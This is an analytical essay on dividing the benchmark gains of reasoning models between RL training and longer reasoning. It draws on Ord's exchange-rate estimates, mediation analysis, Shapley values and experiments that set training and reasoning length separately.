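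The choice of benchmark also limits what we can conclude. On about 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs, the reasoning models were essentially no better, so there was no gain to divide. These included GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken. Most of the others showed an improvement of more than 5 points. Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning helps most when software can easily check an answer, as in mathematics, because such checks also give RL training a clear signal. A split measured on competition problems may therefore not apply to writing or office work, even for the same two models.

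### Trading RL compute for longer reasoning

Companies have since used much more RL compute than they did for the first reasoning models, and a developer may care less about how to divide credit for past gains than about what to increase next. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (20 October 2025), Ord estimated how much extra RL compute would give the same improvement as a certain increase in reasoning length. Calculating this exchange rate requires the slopes of two curves rather than a division of one gain.

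Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. They show o1's accuracy on the AIME, a US mathematics competition, rising with RL compute in one chart and with inference compute (the compute used to answer each question) in the other. Both compute axes are logarithmic and cover a factor of about 100. Over that range, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% with more inference, and from about 33% to 66% with more RL training. Ord takes the slope for RL training to be half the slope for inference.

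If accuracy is a straight-line function of both logarithms, we can write

A = c + r log R + t log T,

where R is RL compute, T is inference compute and c is a constant. Multiplying R by k then raises accuracy as much as multiplying T by k^(r/t). With r/t = ½, the equivalent increase in inference is the square root of the increase in RL compute. Ten times as much RL training is worth about three times as much inference, and 10,000 times as much is worth 100 times.

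Ord checked this against later models. A chart from the launch of o3 shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold, close to the same slope. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL training as o1, and o3 matched o1's accuracy with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 (August 2025) likewise needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering.

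The last comparison adds little support, because Ord doesn't know how much RL training GPT-5 had and says only that the result would fit another tenfold increase. The comparison of o1 with o3 is more informative, but if OpenAI used a newer base model for o3, RL training produced only part of the threefold saving. Ten times as much RL would then help even less than Ord estimates.

Each cause's share of an improvement depends on how much both causes increased, as well as on the exchange rate. Suppose, as on Ord's lines, that ten times as much RL compute adds 15 points and ten times the length adds 30. A developer who uses 1,000 times as much RL compute and triples the length gains 45 points from RL and 14 from length, so length's share is 24%. With ten times as much RL compute and 30 times the length, the total gain is still 59 points, but length's share is 75%.

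To choose between the two increases, a developer needs to know their costs as well as the rate. RL compute for the first reasoning models was tiny compared with pretraining. In Ord's illustration, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost of training by about 9%, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Getting the same benefit from length would triple the cost of every answer. RL training was therefore good value despite its shallow slope. But once a company uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining, a further tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 (July 2025) had reached that point.

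Ord extends the calculation to pretraining. From GPT-1 (2018) to GPT-4 (2023), each model used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Two earlier estimates, one from Andy Jones's 2021 work on board games, put the equivalent increase in inference at about 1,000×. Squaring this gives a millionfold increase in RL compute to match one such jump, which Ord considers infeasible. The calculation combines two conversion rates from different settings, and squaring enlarges any error in the rate between pretraining and inference. For example, if 100 times the pretraining were equivalent to only 300 times the inference, the answer would be 90,000-fold. I would treat the millionfold figure as an illustration of how badly RL might scale, not as a forecast.

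### How well the rate holds up

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), Epoch AI agreed with Ord that using more inference often seems more efficient than giving a model more RL training, if the model can solve the task that way at all. But it found it hard to draw strong conclusions from slopes estimated from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes had no numbers.

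The November 2025 version of Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* partly answers this objection by reproducing a labelled copy of the o1 charts, which confirms that both axes cover a factor of about 100. Small differences in how the charts are read still change the estimate. If we take the rise from 33% to 66% literally, gaining 60 points would take about 4,300 times as much RL compute, not 10,000. The o3 chart implies about 7,400 times. These figures support Ord's general claim that RL had the shallower slope, but not a precise estimate of the compute required.

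A more serious objection is that the slope of the RL curve depends on how developers do the training. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common RL algorithm, on comparable tests. If OpenAI doubled the slope of its own RL curve and the inference curve stayed the same, a 100-fold increase in RL compute would improve performance as much as a 100-fold increase in inference compute, rather than a tenfold one. The experiment used much less compute than o1 or o3, so its result may not apply to them. Still, OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when it was a small part of the cost, and Epoch AI thinks that better training tasks have probably steepened the curve since then.

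Results from 2026 support the general shape of the curve. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), which describes a model released that June, claims long, log-linear improvement from RL, meaning that each tenfold increase in training brings a similar gain. Meta reports that Muse Spark (April 2026) improved log-linearly on its training problems and smoothly on new ones. These results suggest that more RL training continued to improve models, but estimating a new exchange rate between RL training and longer reasoning would require curves for both on the same model and test.

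The best evidence that the rate varies comes from small chess models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, then trained them on examples of written-out reasoning, and finally used RL to train them on chess puzzles. Over the range they tested, each tenfold increase in RL compute added about the same number of points to a given model's score. This gain was larger for models with more pretraining, and rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. They saw the same pattern in a language model they trained on mathematical text. Because the gain from RL compute depends on the base model, a rate estimated from o1 may not hold for a model with better pretraining.

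Shen and colleagues treat their straight lines as the early part of an S-curve, and warn that nobody can reliably estimate where it levels off without a run long enough to reach that point. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derive both straight lines and S-curves as local approximations to the same process. When they predicted the later part of a training run from the early part, how reliable the predictions were depended on the training data and the subject of the test. Extending a line over four or six powers of ten is a much riskier prediction.

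The rate also depends on how a developer uses the extra inference. Ord's estimates mostly concern longer reasoning, but a model can also make many separate attempts at a problem. In the chess experiments, RL training clearly improved the larger models' success on a single attempt, but their chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed and sometimes fell slightly. Cheng and colleagues used RL to train two 2025 models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on mathematics. The most common result, especially on mathematics tests, was that the trained model did better than the original with one attempt per problem but solved fewer problems with 1,024.

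RL training was then worth some amount of extra inference to a user who can make only one attempt, but it hurt a user who can make 1,024 and check which answer is right. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the original Qwen model rarely solved, RL training helped in both cases, raising success from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. So whether RL training helps or hurts can depend on the task and the number of attempts.

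An exchange rate therefore applies at only one point on a pair of curves. Ord's estimates how much more inference would replace a given increase in RL training for a model like o1 on a competition mathematics test, in the range where both curves are still rising steeply. The rate may be completely different at another point. Suppose that longer reasoning adds only 3 points for each tenfold increase, while tenfold more RL training still adds 15. It would then take 100,000 times as much inference to match ten times as much RL. If longer reasoning has stopped helping altogether, no amount of inference would match it. Epoch AI says that this happens in practice, since RL training allows models to perform some tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference.

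This shows why a rate from the middle of the curves can't measure how much RL training matters overall. It doesn't refute Ord, who also thinks that RL training lets models make productive use of longer reasoning. Epoch AI agrees that the new tasks often require long outputs, which users still have to pay for. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (September 2026) wrote in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* that the extent of RL's contribution to reasoning was still debated. They noted that studies of RL compute had found different relationships, including gains that level off.

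### Falling costs and larger tasks

Epoch AI also argues that the cost of extra reasoning falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini (April 2025) needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. GPT-5.2 (December 2025) needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell only threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. More generally, it estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls very roughly 5–10× a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a similar rate using prices for tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

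If the price of a given result fell that fast, a thirtyfold increase in cost would disappear in about one and a half to two years. This weakens Ord's claim that the extra cost is a lasting burden, but it doesn't change his 82% figure. Longer answers could have produced most of the improvement from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet even if they later became almost free. The price also falls for reasons unrelated to either cause, such as better chips. Epoch AI cautions that small models trained on the output of larger ones tend to do unusually well on benchmarks, so the cost of useful work may be falling more slowly than the cost of a given benchmark score.

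The number of tokens fell by a factor of about nine in the FrontierMath comparison. By Ord's rule, RL training alone would have needed about 74 times as much compute to achieve this. The two models differed in other ways, so the saving probably had several causes, and we can't use it to estimate how much RL training contributed.

Developers can also use RL training to shorten reasoning. According to *Life After Llama*, an article about Muse Spark, Meta penalised the model during RL training for using too many reasoning tokens, which it calls "thought compression". Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) much less wordy than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the first reasoning models, RL training and length increased together, which made longer answers seem a necessary result of RL training. If training both raises accuracy and reduces length, length's contribution can be negative, and RL's share of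 the improvement, measured with each model at its actual length, can exceed 100%.

Newer models also use more tokens because people give them larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that this differs from spending more on the same task. A project that would take a person two days needs more tokens than one that would take an hour. If a new model does a job twice as long for twice the cost, its cost relative to a human worker's hasn't changed. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, although its graphs illustrate the idea with made-up data. It accepts that some advances came from spending more relative to human cost, probably including the gold-medal-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

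Laber and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill models (January 2025) simple problems of increasing size, such as adding up longer and longer lists of numbers, and measured the length of their answers. The length of correct answers grew approximately as a power of the size of the problem, and larger models were not systematically more concise. The tasks are artificial, but the results show that a longer answer can reflect a larger problem as well as more effort on the same one.

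Ord's shares for MATH, GPQA Diamond and the mock AIME don't have this ambiguity, because both Claude models answered the same questions. It arises when someone extends his result to AI progress in general and counts every increase in tokens as inference scaling. A reader of Redwood Research's essay proposed checking whether the cost of completing tasks is doubling faster than the length of the tasks, measured by the time they take people. If it is, models are becoming more expensive relative to the human work they replace.

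## Experiments that set training and reasoning length separately

Ord's split for the two Claude models leaves one cell of the four-cell table empty: the older model's score when it reasons 30 times as long as usual. Let x be the number of points the extra length would add to that model's score on MATH level 5.

| | Usual length | 30 times the length |
|---|---|---|
| **Before RL** | Y00 | Y00 + x |
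| **After RL** | Y00 + 6 | Y00 + 34 |

RL training adds 6 points if it is counted first and 34 − x if it is counted last. Its Shapley value, the average of the two, is (40 − x)/2 points, which leaves (28 + x)/2 for length.

| x | Interaction (28 − x) | RL's Shapley value | RL's share of the 34 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 38 | 25 | 74% |
| 0 | 28 | 20 | 59% |
| 10 | 18 | 15 | 44% |
| 28 | 0 | 6 | 18% |
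| 34 | −6 | 3 | 9% |

If extra length is useless without RL training, x is 0 and RL's share is 59%. If length helps just as much before RL as after it, x is 28 and RL's share is Ord's 18% in either order. x could also lie outside this range. The older model might lose track of a long answer and do worse, or long reasoning alone might achieve the whole gain from training and length together.

### Length as a mediator

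Knowing x would complete the table, but length is also a mediator, meaning that RL training has some of its effect by changing length. Medical researchers often study mediators. For example, *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* examines how much of smoking's effect on stroke comes from widening the venules, which are small veins.

Let Y(a, m) be a model's score with training a (0 before RL and 1 after) and reasoning length m. Let M(a) be the reasoning length that a model with training a produces when nobody sets the length. Three effects then have exact definitions, which *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* credits to James Robins and colleagues and to Judea Pearl.

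- The controlled direct effect is Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), the effect of training when the researcher fixes the length at m. It is 6 points at the old length and 34 − x at the new one.
- The natural direct effect is Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)), the effect of training if every answer keeps the length it would have had without RL. It is 6 points.
- The natural indirect effect is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), the effect on the trained model of moving from the old lengths to the new ones. It is 28 points.

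Ord's two boosts are therefore a natural direct effect and a natural indirect effect. As in the crop example, mediation analysis also allows the opposite order. The direct effect at the new length is then 34 − x, and the indirect effect before training is x.

In 2014 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed dividing an effect into four parts in a way that keeps the interaction separate. *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* gives the formulas for a cause and a mediator that each have two levels. Below, M0 and M1 are the reasoning lengths before and after RL, coded 0 for short and 1 for long, and I is the interaction, Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00.

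| Part | Formula | Points on MATH | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | Y10 − Y00 | 6 | Training alone |
| Reference interaction | I × M0 | 0 | Training combined with length the model already had |
| Mediated interaction | I × (M1 − M0) | 28 − x | Training combined with length that training added |
| Pure indirect effect | (Y01 − Y00) × (M1 − M0) | x | Added length alone |

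The older model writes short answers, so M0 is 0 and the reference interaction is zero. If we took the long answer as the reference length instead, the controlled direct effect would be 34 − x and the reference interaction would be x − 28. They would still add up to 6, and the other two parts would not change.

Older methods of mediation analysis assume that the cause and the mediator don't interact (*Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*). Here, that would mean setting x to 28 without running the older model at length. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) notes that researchers often treat the mediated interaction as a nuisance, but argues that it can carry important clinical information. For reasoning models it is the most interesting part, because it measures how much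 RL training improved the model's use of longer answers.

The four parts can be summarized in several ways. If x is 10, they are 6, 0, 18 and 10 points. Longer reasoning is involved in 28 of the 34 points (82%), and some change other than length is involved in 24 (71%). These percentages add up to more than 100% because both include the 18 points of mediated interaction. The older model's gain from RL training as a whole would be all 34 points, because the training also produced the longer answers.

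Experiments can measure these parts one at a time. Comparing the two models at their usual lengths gives only the total of 34. Holding the trained model to the old length separates the 6 from the 28, and running the older model at the new length gives x. Medical researchers have a harder task because they cannot observe how wide a smoker's venules would have been without smoking. A researcher with both versions of a model can give them the same question and record both lengths. The researcher can also easily make the older model write a longer answer, but there are many ways to do it.

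### Telling a model to wait

One way to make a model reason for longer is budget forcing, in which a program adds the word "Wait" when the model tries to finish. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues used it in 2025 on a model called s1. But they had already fine-tuned s1 on examples of written-out reasoning, so their experiment can't show how reasoning length affects a base model.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried similar insertions on a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They also trained a version of the model with RL and tested both on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. RL training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% and average answer length from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model.

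Forcing the base model to write "Wait" did not reproduce the gain. One rule inserted the word whenever the model began a section heading right after a formula, and accuracy fell to 4.5%. Another inserted it whenever it was among the model's five most likely next tokens, and accuracy fell to 6.3%. All 282 answers with six or more of these insertions were wrong, even though the trained model used the word about as often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a fixed rule can interrupt reasoning that was going well.

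The results with these rules show that x can be negative for some ways of prompting a model to reconsider. They don't establish that budget forcing would fail on a base model, because the rules insert "Wait" in the middle of an answer, while budget forcing inserts it at the end.

### A different first word

A gentler method supplies the first words of the answer and lets the base model continue. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* with Olmo-3-7B, whose training data is public. They looked for short openings that the model was already likely to write and that led it to consistent final answers. The best was a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay". On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, this opening raised the base model's accuracy from 42.2% to 77.9%, slightly above the RL-trained model's 75.0%.

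Wang and colleagues also gave the opening to the trained model, completing a four-cell table that varies the opening instead of reasoning length. They tested the models with two prompts, one of which Olmo's developers had used in RL training. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Test and prompt | Base | Base with opening | RL | RL with opening | RL's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
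| MATH-500, RL training prompt | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 75.3% | 46% |
| MATH-500, other prompt | 35.2% | 73.6% | 52.8% | 77.5% | 25% |
| AIME 2024, RL training prompt | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 34.4% | 77% |

In the first row, RL training adds 33 points without the opening and subtracts 3 with it. The interaction is about −35 points, because either change alone produces nearly all of the gain.

RL training also makes the opening more common, so the opening is a mediator too. In Wang and colleagues' own RL run on Olmo-3-7B, the probability of the opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65. Given the same preceding text, the base and trained models disagreed most about the first two tokens and largely agreed afterwards. When Wang and colleagues fixed the opening before starting RL, the training added little.

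The "Okay" opening lengthened the base model's average answer from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but length doesn't explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues also tried ten openings made of randomly chosen tokens. All ten lengthened the answers, but accuracy ranged from 27% to 47%, compared with 42% with no fixed opening. The random opening that produced the longest answers, averaging 11,540 tokens, gave 33% accuracy. If x is the base model's gain from writing more, it ranges from −15 to +6 points with the random openings and is about +35 with "Okay".

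In another test, the researchers cut answers off at the same number of tokens and graded them again. Answers with the "Okay" opening did better than ordinary ones at every limit of 1,000 tokens or more, so the opening improves the reasoning as well as lengthening it. The same may be true of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode, in which case part of the gain Ord credits to length comes from a different way of reasoning.

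The opening worked because of what the base model had already learned. Late in pretraining, Olmo's developers had included artificial examples of long reasoning, and 83% of them began with "Okay". To test the connection, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout this late-stage data and repeated that stage of training. When answers started with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, while a model trained on the original data scored 2.4%. So Olmo's "base" model had already been trained on some long reasoning, though not through RL. A model without such examples might gain much less from a fixed opening.

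Results vary for other models. The chosen openings added only 2–3 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already wrote out solutions. With four worked examples in its prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 18.7% without a fixed opening and 15.3% with "Okay", even though its average answer grew from 2,880 to 4,718 tokens.

The opening also produces a smaller share of RL's gain on harder problems. On AIME 2024, it gave Olmo-3-7B about half of the RL model's improvement, although that test has just 30 problems. Zhang and colleagues found that starting with "Alright" raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on their AIME problems from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from RL.

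To find the rest of the gain, Zhang and colleagues ran the base and trained models side by side. They used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, and the base model's token everywhere else. The trained model contributed only about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, which recovered 90% of the gain from RL. The average length rose to 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's average. All of these answers began with "Alright", so the later replacements added 5.2 points to the accuracy achieved with the opening alone. Zhang and colleagues warn that such percentages are not separate causal contributions, because the effects may overlap.

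This experiment helps explain why length is hard to add without training. The trained model's answers are long because of many small choices, such as when to check a total or restart a calculation. Forcing a model to generate more tokens without those choices produces a different kind of long answer.

### Many attempts instead of one long answer

A user can also spend more tokens by asking a base model the same question several times. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues reported that base models catch up with their RL-trained versions when both make many attempts and one correct answer is enough. Zhang and colleagues found the same on AIME with Qwen3-4B. Both models can make any number of attempts, so repeated sampling easily fills all four cells. The last column below splits the total gain from one attempt with the base model to k attempts with the trained model.

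| Attempts (k) | Base solves | RL solves | Difference (points) | RL's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 9.5 | 100% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 8.8 | 47% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 8.4 | 31% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 8.6 | 22% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | −0.2 | 9% |

RL training adds 8–10 points at any number of attempts up to 64, so the effects of training and attempts are nearly additive over that range. RL's share of the total gain still falls from 100% to 22%, because making more attempts adds more points. By 256 attempts, RL training no longer gives an advantage.

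A count of attempts doesn't reflect the length of each answer. In Zhang and colleagues' main run, the base model was about as likely to solve a problem in four attempts as the trained model was in one, but its four answers used about 13,000 tokens in total, twice as many as the trained model's single answer.

The table also assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer among the wrong ones. Without such a check, a user might take the most common of 16 answers. This voting gives 16.7% for the base model and 25.8% for the trained one, averaged over the four years of AIME problems. Because voting raises scores less than a perfect check does, RL's Shapley share at 16 attempts is 58% with voting, compared with 31% in the table. A single answer from the trained model scores 19.3%, which is higher than the base model's score with voting, even though the base model's 16 answers use eight times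 as many tokens.

In *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the result depends on how a program picks each token. They compared a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, with its RL-trained version on MATH-500, using 24 decoding methods and giving both models the same number of attempts. With one, two or four attempts, the RL-trained model did better under all 24 methods. The base model matched or beat it under two methods with eight attempts, and under 13 methods with 16 attempts.

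They summarised the relationship with the formula

N_base ≈ α × N_RL^β,

where N_base is the number of attempts a base model needs to match N_RL attempts by the trained one. For example, if α were 4 and β were ½, one attempt by the trained model would be worth four by the base model, but 16 would be worth only 16. On MATH-500 the fitted β was below 1, so RL's advantage shrank as attempts increased. On GPQA, β was close to 1, which means that the trained model's attempts kept roughly the same relative value. On AIME, scores were too close to zero to say much.

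For the original model, the formula predicted the trained version's scores with an average error of 3.4 points, and it did nearly as well on models that Sun and colleagues added later. They conclude that much of RL's benefit under this training method comes from raising the probability of answers the base model could already reach. They don't extend this conclusion to all RL training, and they cite other work in which models trained for longer solved problems that the base model had failed in many attempts.

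### Spending more without writing more

Power sampling, which Aayush Karan and Yilun Du applied to reasoning in 2025, uses extra computation to find answers to which a base model assigns high probability. It raises each answer's probability to a power and rescales the results. With a power of 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. There are too many possible answers to list, so a program approximates this by repeatedly rewriting part of an answer and using the model's probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version.

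Karan and Du reported that power sampling came close to RL training on MATH-500. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller benefit with the same settings. Power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5% on MATH-500, while RL training raised it to 84.4%. Across three pairs of models, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from RL. On AIME, it did not consistently improve results, and the share of answers with no final result rose from 12% to 22%.

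Power sampling may therefore explain part of what RL training does on easier problems, but it doesn't show how a base model performs with longer answers. It generates and discards a lot of text, while the final answer stays within the same limit of 8,192 tokens. Power sampling belongs in the comparison if "length" means the computation a user pays for, but hardly does if it means the tokens in the final answer.

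### What counts as the same length

Zhang and colleagues' experiments allow a comparison of several candidates for Y01 on the same base model and 120 problems. The base model scores 10.0% in one ordinary attempt, and RL training adds 9.3 points.

| Change to the base model's reasoning | Accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting "Wait" after formulas | 4.5% | −5.5 |
| Power sampling at selected positions | 9.8% | −0.2 |
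| Starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | +3.2 |
| Taking the most common of 16 answers | 16.7% | +6.7 |
| Taking any correct answer among 16 | 30.0% | +20.0 |

The methods use different amounts of computation, which accounts for some of the spread. But the last two rows come from the same answers and still differ by 13 points. This model has no single x, because "give it more reasoning" describes several different interventions.

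A researcher could instead teach the base model to reason at length by fine-tuning it on long worked solutions. Its reasoning would probably then be closest to the trained model's, but this would add a second kind of training to the cell that is supposed to have none. This version of Y01 would therefore suit a study comparing RL with other ways to teach reasoning, but not one measuring what any reasoning training adds.

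The opposite cell, the trained model at a short length, is ambiguous too. A program can cut off a model that learned to write long answers, perhaps before it reaches a result. Or developers can limit the length during RL training, so that the model learns to finish in time.

*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) describes an experiment of the second kind. The researchers trained models on mathematics with different limits on reasoning length. They tested each model at its own training limit and again at a limit of 4,096 tokens. Raising the training limit above 256 tokens brought no clear improvement on problems similar to the training data, but on different kinds of problems, higher training limits kept helping in both tests.

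The second test is more informative because every model had the same limit when answering, so the differences must have come from the length allowed during training. With training limits of 128 and 256 tokens, the models earned almost no reward for tens or hundreds of passes through the data. Their answers then suddenly became shorter and their rewards began to rise, until they were answering with little intermediate reasoning. RL training under a short limit evidently taught the models something different from RL training under a long one. A four-cell table therefore has to specify the length allowed during training as well as during the test.

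### Towards a full grid

Developers can test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of RL training, at several reasoning lengths. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. It gives scores on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, for one checkpoint from before RL training and three from during or after it, and plots them against both the requested reasoning effort and the actual output length.

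At similar lengths, the RL checkpoints did better than the earlier one, so RL had a direct effect. RL also widened the range of effort settings over which more reasoning kept helping. This suggests a positive interaction, in which RL adds more at high effort than at low effort. In the experiments with Olmo's opening, the interaction was strongly negative, and with repeated sampling it was close to zero until the number of attempts became very large.

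At the same high effort setting, Beam scored 35% after 79% of its RL training and 41% at the end. Reflection added harder software tasks between those checkpoints, so the 6-point gain combines the effects of more training and different training material. Reflection had also already fine-tuned the first checkpoint on successful work by an earlier version of Beam, so it was not a bare base model. RL training taught the model to adjust its length to the effort setting, so two checkpoints may write different amounts at the same setting. Plotting the scores against actual length avoids this last problem, but then the models determine the lengths, rather than the researcher.

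A better grid would start from the base model, keep the training tasks the same and use one stated method to set the length. The invented scores below match Ord's 6 and 34 points and assume x is 10. Bold marks the length each model produces by default.

| | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | **40%** | 48% | 50% |
| **Half of RL training** | 44% | **60%** | 66% |
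| **All of RL training** | 46% | 64% | **74%** |

Comparing only released models at their usual lengths gives 40%, 60% and 74%. The full grid also shows that RL training adds 6 points at 1,000 tokens, 16 at 5,000 and 24 at 30,000. Going from 5,000 to 30,000 tokens adds 2 points for the base model but 10 for the fully trained one. A developer who knew the costs could use these figures to decide whether to continue training or allow longer answers. Repeating the grid with forced continuation, fixed openings and repeated sampling would show how much the results depend on how the researcher sets the length.

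RL's share of the 34 points would remain a matter of convention. It is 18% if we count RL first, 71% if we count it last and 44% if we average the two orders. We could also divide the improvement into two steps, from 40% to 60% and from 60% to 74%, and average the orders within each step. RL would then get 8 points from the first step and 6 from the second, or 41% of the total. More checkpoints would allow smaller steps, but RL's share would still depend on the path training took, as it does when growth accountants add up contributions year by year.
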